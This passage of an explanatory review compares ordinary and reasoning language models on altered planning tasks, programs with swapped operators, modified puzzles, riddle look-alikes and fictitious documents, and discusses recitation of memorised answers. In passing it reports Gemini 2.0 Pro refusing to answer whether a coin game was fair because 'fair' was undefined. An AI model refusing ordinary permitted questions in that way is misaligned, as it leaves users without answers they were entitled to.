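Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap could be due to chance. If its results on the two versions are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is about −3 to 11 points, compared with 7 to 22 for GPT-5. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer floor-painting tasks but four more transport tasks.

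Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Corrêa and colleagues interpret the extra computation as compensation for the missing meanings. Some of the increase may simply come from the replacement names, since a random string usually takes more tokens than an English word and a long plan repeats its names many times. Runs that reached the limit may also have widened the measured gap.

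The model's traces also show that it often recognised the original puzzle in the altered version. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile from their structure, but never the other four domains. Its score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. Recognition may have helped on particular tasks, but the model didn't need it to keep most of its score on the standard versions.

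### Familiar operators with new meanings

Random strings have no prior meaning for a model to set aside. Familiar symbols with new meanings do, and a small invented program shows the difference:

```
a = 10;
b = 3;
if (a > b) { c = a + b; } else { c = a * b; }
```

Under the usual rules, 10 is greater than 3, so the program adds the numbers and *c* is 13. The prompt could swap the meanings of some operators, so that `>` tests for "less than", `+` subtracts and `*` divides. The test then fails, the program takes the second branch, and *c* is 3, the result of whole-number division of 10 by 3. A model that answers 13 has made a recitation error. Alternatively, the prompt could define ★ as addition and write `a ★ b` in place of `a + b`, with other new symbols for the remaining operators. The answer is 13 again, and the model has to look up what each symbol means, but the symbols have no earlier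 meanings to interfere.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, made both changes to a small version of C. Each prompt contained a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and the models had to give the final value of every variable. The new symbols were letters of the Caucasian Albanian script, which few texts contain. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 162 short programs adapted from human-written ones, with the rules in the coarser of the two notations tested.

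| Model | Standard | Swapped | New symbols | Gap, swapped | Gap, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 26 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 | 76 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, direct answer | 29 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 | 72 | 19 |
| DS-Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 86 | 30 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 27 | 16 |
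| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 59 | 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 20 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 3 | 6 |

The last five are reasoning models. DS-Llama 70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning traces written by R1, so the three Llama rows are closer to a controlled comparison than the rest. Writing out the steps raised Llama's accuracy by 46 points under the standard rules and by 44 points with new symbols, but did not raise it when the operators were swapped. DS-Llama was even more accurate under the standard rules, but did not improve under the swapped ones. As accuracy on ordinary programs rose, the gap between standard and swapped rules therefore grew from 25 to 72 to 86 points.

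The toy model of wrong starts predicts this pattern. If a language model interprets `+` as addition in nearly every trace, executing the steps more accurately only makes it reach the same wrong answer more consistently. One could test this explanation by counting how many of the wrong answers would be correct under the operators' ordinary meanings.

New symbols act more like extra steps in a task, because the model must look up and remember each one, and written reasoning gives it room to do so. Thimmaiah and colleagues explain the difference similarly, saying that swapping keeps the code looking familiar but changes what it does, so the model must override associations from its training. Failure to understand the notation is an unlikely cause, because in a separate multiple-choice check, most models matched formal rules, including the swapped ones, to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly.

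The reasoning models did make some use of the rules in the prompt. Providing the standard rules raised DS-Llama's accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent, while the accuracy of Llama-3.3's direct answers fell from 32 to 29 per cent. DS-Llama could evidently use formal rules that agreed with its training, although it seldom followed rules that conflicted with it.

Rewriting the rules in a different notation changed some swap scores substantially. QwQ 32B scored 71 per cent with the coarser rules but only 7 per cent with finer ones that describe each small step of a calculation, while o3-mini rose from 41 to 63 per cent with the finer rules. The standard deviation over three runs never exceeded 5.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these changes. Swap scores seem to depend heavily on whether something in the prompt gets the model to consult the rules at all.

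Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no gap in either notation, and GPT-5-mini had a gap of about 20 points for swapping. These are the most encouraging results in the comparison, but the programs were short, with a median of 19 lines. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested longer programs that a language model had translated from C++, and very complicated, randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines.

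| Model and programs | Standard | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, translated | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini, random | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, random | 69 | 26 | 49 |

Gemini's swap gap grew from 3 points on the short programs to 9 on the translated ones and 43 on the random ones. Its difference in log-odds also rose, from 1.0 on the translated programs to 1.8 on the random ones, so accuracy falling further below the ceiling doesn't explain all of the increase. As with o1-preview on its harder sorting task, the gap nearly disappeared on easy questions but returned on difficult ones. One possible reason is that a long program gives the model hundreds of chances to revert to an operator's usual meaning, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong.

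New symbols sometimes do more damage than swapped operators. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used the same language for a simpler task, in which a model had to decide whether a program would run without error and, if not, which rule it broke. On the short programs, the median loss across models and notations was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols. The reasoning model DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was an exception, as its score fell from 99 to 77 per cent with swapped operators but only to 98 per cent with new symbols. In the finer notation, its score fell from 98 per cent to 71 per cent with swapped operators and 88 per cent with new symbols.

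The kinds of error in these programs probably explain the reversal. There were valid programs and five equally common kinds of faulty ones, two of which had a `break` or `continue` command outside a loop. New symbols disguise those commands, but swapping doesn't change them. Among the faults, swapping mainly affects division by zero, because the division symbol now looks like multiplication. A model that missed only that kind of fault would lose about 17 points, and the three strongest models lost between 18 and 27. How much a swap lowers a model's score therefore depends on how often a swapped symbol determines the answer.

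Step-by-step prompting helped with new symbols in this task too, but less consistently with swaps. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an ordinary model, it narrowed the new-symbol gap from 31 to 27 points in the coarser notation and from 47 to 29 in the finer one. The swap gap widened from 13 to 18 points in the coarser notation and narrowed from 21 to 19 in the finer one. Marinov and colleagues also chose new symbols that each count as a single token, so the remaining losses are less likely to come from how models split up rare characters.

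### Mathematics with invented rules

The same conflict between a stated rule and a memorised one appears in ordinary mathematics problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* tested two small models on problems in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had replaced the central rule with a false one. Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On the altered problems, scores fell by 33.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model (from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent) and by 28.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

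In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the model has to find the value of (3*x* − 2)/(*x* − 2) when *x* is 0. The numerator becomes 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, the denominator is −2, and the answer is 3. The model followed the usual order and answered 1. In another problem, the prompt defines average speed as time divided by distance, but the model divided distance by time. The speed problem takes no more work than the familiar version, so extra steps can't explain the error.

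Gemini also wrote the solutions to the altered problems, so some of them may be faulty. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93 per cent unambiguous and 95 per cent solvable. Even if no problem had both faults and every fault turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the faults would explain only about 12 of the 34 points the larger model lost. But the paper's conclusion that the model is a "pattern-matching engine" goes too far, because the larger model still answered 41 per cent of the altered problems correctly, and a correct answer had to use the invented rule.

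The experiment also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning widened or narrowed the gap, because only the trained models were tested on the altered problems. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the standard mathematics test from 68.8 to about 74 per cent, so the gap narrowed only if its accuracy on the altered problems rose by more than about 5 points.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, reinforcement learning on 2,000 closely related problems raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.25 points on the problems most like those in its training and lowered it by 2.5 points on the least similar. This suggests that such training can favour familiar material, at least when the training set is narrow. However, each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems, and the groups contained different problems rather than altered versions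 of the same ones.

### More than the length of reasoning changes

OpenAI trained GPT-5 after GPT-4.1, and the two may differ in size, training data and much else besides the length of their reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement in planning is likely due to its training on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but this training could have taught the model skills that it would have even when answering briefly, or taught it to make good use of a long reasoning trace. Comparing the two models' scores can't separate these effects. Comparisons on famous puzzles with one condition changed have the same weakness.

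DS-Llama and Llama-3.3 share most of their training, which removes some of these differences, but the main one remains because DeepSeek's additional training both changed the model's weights and made it write longer traces. Step-by-step prompting leaves the weights alone, so comparing Llama's direct and step-by-step answers gives better evidence about the effect of test-time compute itself. With step-by-step prompting, the gap barely changed for new symbols and widened greatly for swapped operators. But the prompt brought out only reasoning that an ordinary model can do, and a model trained to check its work might use the same number of tokens quite differently.

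Newer models may also have trained on the altered tasks. PlanBench had been public for two years when o1 appeared, and an altered version that appears often enough in training data becomes familiar too. Using new random strings guards against memorised answers, but a company could still train its models on similarly altered planning problems and shrink the gap without changing how long they reason.

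Token counts can't show whether extra reasoning causes the better results either. o1-preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote more on some altered tasks and did far better on them than ordinary models. But models also write more when they find a question hard, so a long trace may reflect difficulty as much as it contributes to success. Measuring what the extra tokens contribute requires changing only the reasoning budget while keeping the model and questions the same.

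## Reasoning models on famous puzzles with one condition changed

Famous puzzles make recitation errors easy to recognise, because the wrong answer is usually the well-known answer to the original. In one school problem, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water travels on a river that flows at 3 km/h. The boat "spends 8 hours traveling from upstream location A to downstream location B", and the solver has to find how long the return takes. With the current, the boat does 18 km/h and covers 144 km in 8 hours. It returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours.

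The altered problem replaces "traveling" with "drifting". A drifting boat moves only as fast as the river, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to this version too. In the reasoning summary that OpenAI displays, o1 restated the problem without the word "drifting" and then did the familiar calculation correctly. It made the same mistake when the boat was "floating", but noticed the difference when the problem used both words. The altered calculation is no longer than the original, and o1 evidently knew what drifting implies, so its mistake was to set up the problem incorrectly at the start.

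Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built RoR-Bench from 158 text problems in Chinese, mostly brain-teasers and children's puzzles, each paired with an altered version. The set also has 57 pairs with images. Seventeen annotators changed a condition in each problem, using as few words as possible. The new problem had to need a different idea, so changing only the numbers was not allowed. Twenty-three models answered every text problem five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key.

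On average, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points from the original problems to the altered ones. The table compares four ordinary models with their closest reasoning counterparts. In the Claude and Gemini rows, the counterpart is the same model with its reasoning mode switched on.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Original, per cent | Altered, per cent | Gap in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
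| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 77.3 → 80.0 | 26.8 → 25.1 | 51 → 55 | 2.2 → 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning off → on | 73.7 → 81.9 | 21.4 → 23.8 | 52 → 58 | 2.3 → 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 71.9 → 86.5 | 18.7 → 22.7 | 53 → 64 | 2.4 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 72.9 → 86.1 | 21.3 → 29.9 | 52 → 56 | 2.3 → 2.7 |

The gap is wider for the reasoning model in every row, on both measures. Reasoning models scored 3 to 15 points higher than their counterparts on the original problems, but the difference on the altered problems was only −2 to +9 points. The toy model of wrong starts predicts this pattern.

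The Claude and Gemini rows are the best evidence, because only the reasoning mode changed. Treating all 790 answers behind each score as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±6 points for each model's change in the gap. But a model's five answers to the same problem tend to agree, and counting them as one increases that to about ±13 points. The wider gaps could therefore be due to chance, but a large narrowing is unlikely. Yan and colleagues conclude that long reasoning doesn't seem to help on the altered problems. That is a little too strong for o1, which had the highest score on them, though only 3 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning.

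Two features of the problems widen the gaps. The annotators chose originals that leading models could already solve, which raises the original scores. And 32 of the altered problems, including one that asks for the odd ball among several when the balance is inaccurate, have no solution. o1 got 14 per cent of these right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3 per cent. But the unsolvable problems explain little of the overall result, because without them o1 would still score only 34 per cent on the altered problems and R1 only 28 per cent.

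Yan and colleagues report larger gaps than earlier work on altered mathematics problems, including *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). That set has 279 problems, with simple changes that leave the original method usable and hard changes that don't. The original problems require more mathematical knowledge than a children's puzzle, and fewer people know them by heart. The difference in gaps would make sense if models are more likely to fall back on the original solution when the problem is more famous, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

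### Puzzles made trivial

The same two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, compare very differently on another set of puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and made small edits that made the answer obvious, calling the results "unpuzzles". In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third opens or closes every third one, depending on its current state, and so on. Ten lockers are open at the end, because a locker stays open only if its number has an odd number of divisors, and only square numbers do. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 lockers open. A Gemini model answered 10 both times.

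GPT-4o solved 75.3 per cent of the originals and 19.6 per cent of the trivial versions, a gap of 56 points. For o1 the scores were 86.7 and 59.8 per cent, so its gap was 27 points. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had the smallest gap of the ten models, with 87.6 and 74.2 per cent. On average, the gap was 25 points for the four reasoning models and 43 points for the six ordinary ones. (These figures come from the paper's table of scores. Its text gives a range of gaps that doesn't match.)

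However, not every reasoning model had a smaller gap than the models run without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Malek and colleagues ran without its reasoning mode, had a gap of 29 points, about the same as the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (28) and o1 (27) and slightly smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro (31), also a reasoning model. Measured in log-odds, only o3 had a smaller gap than Claude.

The way annotators chose the puzzles also affects the comparison. Malek and colleagues told them to check that large models still got each trivial version wrong, and to start again if the models got it right. This inflates every gap, probably most for the models used for checking. If those were mainly older, non-reasoning models, a newer reasoning model would look better by comparison even if it were no less prone to recitation. This may partly explain why o1 leads GPT-4o by 40 points on the trivial puzzles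 but by only 9 points on the altered problems in RoR-Bench. o1's lead on RoR-Bench would still be about 9 points without the unsolvable problems, so they don't explain the difference.

Human annotators also read the solutions and marked any material that belonged to the original puzzle. o1 gave a wrong answer with a near-copy of the original solution for 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 20, and GPT-4o for 31. The reasoning models made fewer mistakes, but of the same kind. Material from the original puzzle appeared in 63 of GPT-4o's 78 wrong answers (81 per cent) and 32 of o1's 39 (82 per cent).

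A model can also reach the right answer by reciting. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and the proof uses the remainders when the numbers are divided by three. The trivial version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that they can all become the same colour, but it did so by repeating the remainder argument, finding that it no longer rules out an all-maroon island, and concluding that one must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an outcome that the remainders allow could still be impossible for another reason. Six of o1's right answers contained leftover material of some kind.

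As a control, Malek and colleagues then had a model rewrite the trivial versions of 64 puzzles in new settings, keeping the logic and answers the same. In one, the chameleons became football fans who change teams. If resemblance to a famous puzzle did no harm, a model would score about the same on both trivial versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary models first.

| Model | Original | Trivial | Trivial, reworded | Gain from rewording |
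|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

All nine models did better when the puzzle was reworded so that it no longer resembled the famous one. The average gain was 13 points for the ordinary models and 9 for the reasoning models, so reasoning models seem somewhat less susceptible to the resemblance. But a difference of 5 points is only about three puzzles. Malek and colleagues also kept a reworded puzzle only if the model that wrote it could solve it, which favours scores on the reworded puzzles, at least for o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

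The scores on the reworded puzzles are a better baseline here than the scores on the originals. o3 has no gap between its scores on the original and trivial puzzles in this subset, but the trivial puzzles should be easier. A model that answered each question as written would therefore score higher on the trivial puzzles, which would make its gap negative. For the same reason, the positive gaps of the other models understate how much the resemblance to the original puzzles lowers their scores.

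Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version, Flash Thinking, are the most closely related pair in the table. They scored almost the same on the original puzzles, but Flash Thinking scored 17 points lower on the trivial ones and 22 points lower on the reworded ones, which had no famous solution to repeat. Flash Thinking therefore seems to have been worse at easy questions in general, rather than more likely to repeat a famous solution.

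Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a clearer advantage for reasoning models. They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand and tested eleven models. In one variant, a man must measure out 4 litres to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly 4 litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything. o3 solved 59.7 per cent of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5 per cent. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. *PHANTOM RECALL* reports nearly perfect accuracy on the original puzzles, which implies gaps of roughly 40 points for o3 and 70 for GPT-4o.

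Their other comparisons show smaller differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues label each pair "thinking" and "non-thinking", but these are separate models, and the thinking Claude model is also from a later generation. The Claude difference could also be chance, since Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that 3.5 Sonnet missed, and 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 that Sonnet 4 missed.

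They also tried to improve the reasoning of five small open models by changing the prompt. They told the models to read the puzzle twice, show every step, check the answer against the question, and avoid memorised solutions and assumptions about anything the puzzle left unstated. Accuracy rose by between 4.7 points (from 30.9 to 35.6 per cent for Llama) and 10.1 points (from 26.8 to 36.9 per cent for InternLM). The best of the five, Qwen, went from 49.7 to 56.4 per cent. The models wrote out their steps under both the old and new prompts, so the gain probably came more from the new instructions on how to reason than from step-by-step reasoning itself.

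### Riddles and their look-alikes in 2026

The models discussed so far all date from 2025 or earlier. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested some older models and several newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. For example, the answer to "Has keys but can't open locks. What am I?" is a piano. The altered version is "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", and the answer is a locksmith, or anyone with keys. A model that still answers "a piano" has repeated the answer to the original riddle.

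Each of nine models answered all 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. Fascendini and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. The marking was lenient, because any answer that fitted the text counted as correct. For example, one riddle describes a cowboy who arrives and leaves on Sunday, and the solution is that Sunday is his horse. In the look-alike, he leaves on Monday after one night, but an answer that called the horse Sunday still counted if its explanation made sense.

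Even so, the models averaged 84.9 per cent on the riddles and 50.7 per cent on the look-alikes. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of riddles that the model could complete almost word for word when given the first 40 per cent of the text.

| Model | Riddles | Look-alikes | Gap in points | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 63.1 | 43% |
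| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 23.0 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 17.4 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 | 43% |

Fascendini and colleagues gave 100 adults three riddles and three altered look-alikes each, with no time limit. Unlike the models, the adults did better on the look-alikes, solving 80.5 per cent of them and 50.5 per cent of the riddles. Since the look-alikes were easier for people, extra difficulty can't easily explain the models' lower scores on them. Of the models' wrong answers to look-alikes, 90.8 per cent came from treating the question as if it had a trick.

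Newer or larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 on both the riddles and the look-alikes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the riddles but the worst on the look-alikes, where the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat it by 23 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. A statistical adjustment for differences in riddle difficulty brings its scores even closer together, to 97.8 and 91.1 per cent. The gap is still statistically significant, but no other model comes close to its score on the look-alikes. It also had the smallest gap in the 2026 planning tests when random strings replaced the names.

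These results best show how recent models handle altered riddles, but they don't test longer reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues state that no response used a thinking mode. They switched it off for Qwen and ran the other eight models at their default settings. Google's Pro models normally reason before answering by default, so the two Gemini Pro models may have done some reasoning that the researchers didn't see. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got fewer than half of the look-alikes right. The other models might do better with a reasoning mode switched on, as o3 did on the trivial puzzles.

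The recall test links the gap to memory. Across the nine models, those that could complete more riddles word for word also solved more of them (rank correlation 0.88). Fascendini and colleagues also compared individual riddles and found that when a model recalled a riddle's wording one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the look-alike were 24% lower.

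Suppose a model solves a riddle 85 per cent of the time and a look-alike 50 per cent of the time. These ratios would change those scores to 89 and 43 per cent, widening the gap from 35 points to 46. Better memory of the original goes with higher accuracy on it and lower accuracy on the look-alike. This evidence is only a correlation, and the most famous riddles may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how strongly their wording suggests a trick.

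A model that has memorised a riddle doesn't always recite the answer when given a look-alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 43 per cent of the riddles, more than any other model, and both looked for a trick in about 98 per cent of the real ones. But Opus also looked for a trick in about 78 per cent of the look-alikes, while Gemini did so in only about 3 per cent. Gemini seems to have checked whether the memorised answer fitted.

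### Assuming a typo or a trick

A reader who sees one odd word in a famous puzzle may reasonably assume it is a mistake. On this view, a model that answers the original question is being helpful, and the gap reflects a different interpretation of what the user meant rather than a failure to reason. For example, in one famous puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and starts walking. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In a variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide.

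GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One of them explained that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a sensible reading of an odd sentence, and someone who typed it into a chatbot could well have wanted 3/4, so counting the answer as a recitation error is harsh.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the models were treating the changed conditions as typos. Before each altered problem, they added a guarantee that it contained no mistakes and an instruction to follow its literal meaning. The average drop in score from the original problems to the altered ones shrank only from 52 to 47 points. o1 showed the clearest improvement. Its score on the altered problems rose from 29.9 to 41.0 per cent with no loss on the originals, which closed 11 points of a 56-point gap. DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 22.7 to 26.3 per cent. Assumed typos may therefore explain about a fifth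 of o1's gap and less of R1's, unless the models ignored the guarantee just as they had ignored the changed condition.

A stronger hint combined the guarantee with the original problem and its solution, given in the prompt as a worked example, so that a model could compare the two versions directly. With this hint, o1 scored 49.4 per cent on the altered problems and R1 scored 29.0 per cent, both far below the 86 per cent they had scored on the originals.

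Reasoning didn't make models respond better to the guarantee. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 26.8 to 35.4 per cent on the altered problems without reasoning, and from 25.1 to 29.2 per cent with it. But models without reasoning often became too quick to find fault with the original problems, and scored lower on them. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 73.7 to 61.8 per cent on the originals without reasoning, compared with a fall from 81.9 to 79.4 per cent with it. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals dropped by 37 points. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the problem hadn't defined "fair". For Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning, about two thirds of the narrowing of the gap came from lower scores on the originals rather than higher scores on the altered problems.

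The objection is strongest for unsolvable problems, since people who ask a question usually believe that it has an answer. For these problems, Yan and colleagues combined the guarantee with a worked example of another unsolvable problem, which should make clear that "no solution" is an acceptable reply. Among ordinary models, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13 to 58 per cent and GPT-4o's from 6 to 47. Among reasoning models, o1's rose from 14 to 41 per cent and R1's only from 3 to 11. The figures are rough because there were only 32 problems, but the two ordinary OpenAI models gained more from this help than the reasoning models did.

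The reworded puzzles of Malek and colleagues can't show whether models recite the familiar answer or charitably repair what they take to be a typo. Models can often handle the logic of a trivial puzzle when it doesn't look famous, which rules out a simple lack of ability. But rewording also removes the resemblance to a famous original that a model might "correct" the puzzle to, so both explanations predict higher scores after rewording.

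The human results from the riddles are stronger evidence, but they also have a weakness. Half of the questions each person saw were real riddles, which might have led them to expect tricks everywhere, yet they looked for a trick in only 11.6 per cent of the look-alikes. Most readers evidently took the text as it stood. But people can suspect a typo only if they know the original riddle, and these participants solved only half of the real ones. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles as well as the models do, and some of those people might well answer "a piano".

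Some errors don't fit the typo explanation, because the model states the changed condition and still reaches the old answer. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose one of three rooms, one of which holds lions that haven't eaten for three years. That room is safe because the lions must be dead. In a variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the lions haven't eaten for three days. One model repeated "three days" several times but still argued that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. It used a false claim about lions to support the familiar answer, rather than treating "days" as a typo for "years".

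Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of the objection that concerns tricks instead of typos. In this version, it is statistically reasonable for a model to expect a trick, because almost every text that looks like a riddle is one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether the question in front of it needs a trick. Expecting a trick would be easier to defend if models that read the look-alikes literally missed real riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86 per cent of the look-alikes and 96 per cent of the riddles with the same prompt.

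## The same model at different reasoning budgets

Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score on altered riddles could come from its training, from reasoning it did before it answered, or from both. Running one model at several reasoning budgets gives the most direct evidence on whether test-time compute closes the gap, because only the amount of reasoning changes. The experiment has to measure both the default and the altered variant at every budget, but most studies that vary the budget use only standard tests, and most studies of altered tasks run each model at a single setting. Yan and colleagues found that the gap did not narrow when they switched reasoning on in two models, but that comparison doesn't show what happens as reasoning gets longer.

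### Real and fictitious documents

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, compared how well models answer questions about real and invented documents. They took 100 short texts on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then turned each text into a template by replacing its names, numbers and dates with labelled slots, which they filled with invented content. Rules keep the invented texts coherent. Dates must stay in their original order, and if a text reports 14 casualties, 9 of them injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. They filled each template ten times, which produced 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 factual ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and human annotators checked them all, correcting almost half of the questions or answers.

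In one fictitious document, "Velanthor" is liberated in 1938 and its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" is formed in 1949, and the question is how many years passed between the two events. The factual version requires the same subtraction with real names and dates, so the two versions take the same number of steps and differ only in how familiar the content is. This alteration is more like using random names in the planning problems than swapping operators in the programs.

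Tighidet and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning by running GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at low, medium and high effort. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns are calculated from those accuracies.

| Effort | Factual | Fictitious | Gap in points (95% interval) | Ratio of error rates | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
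| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 (1.44 to 4.77) | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 (2.89 to 5.86) | 1.76 | 0.61 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 (2.80 to 5.98) | 1.59 | 0.51 |

Accuracy rose by 3.50 points on the factual questions and 2.25 points on the fictitious ones from low to medium effort. It then fell by about 1.6 points on both at high effort, a pattern that also occurs on ordinary benchmarks. All of these changes are statistically significant. The gap between factual and fictitious questions is significant at every setting, but it does not change significantly from one setting to another.

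The gap was wider at medium and high effort than at low effort on all three measures, though this could be chance. If the settings are treated as independent, the estimated change from low to high effort lies between a narrowing of about 1 point and a widening of about 3.6 points. Extra effort may have widened the gap or left it unchanged, but it is unlikely to have closed more than about a third of it.

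These totals combine three kinds of questions. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B scored 7.0 points lower with the fictitious version on questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, and 3.0 points lower on questions whose answers stay the same. It scored slightly higher with the fictitious version on questions the document can't answer, where it should decline. Because the effort comparison pools all three kinds, the loss on the first kind could change more with effort than the totals show.

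When models got a fictitious question wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the time, so few of the errors came from recitation. The rate stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent in four models when the researchers kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, which should have made the memorised answers easier to recall. Unfamiliar content may instead make slips more likely. Extra reasoning would then narrow the gap if it caught the same share of slips in both versions, but medium effort removed 38 per cent of the errors on factual questions and only 18 per cent on fictitious ones.

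Tighidet and colleagues also compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained to reason at length. On questions that need more than finding a stated fact, the reasoning version scored 15.00 points higher with factual documents and 12.62 points higher with fictitious ones, so its gap between the two kinds of document was 2.38 points wider. The two versions also differ in training, as Llama-3.3 and DS-Llama do, so this comparison is weaker evidence about test-time compute.

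The reasoning version's wider gap also comes entirely from questions the documents can't answer. On these, the instruction-following version did 4.2 points better with fictitious documents, while the reasoning version did 5.5 points worse. On questions whose answer changes with the document, the two versions had almost equal gaps, at 7.8 and 8.1 points, and on questions whose answer stays the same, the reasoning version had the smaller gap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that learning to reason made OLMo-3 more dependent on familiar facts.

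### When a higher setting adds little reasoning

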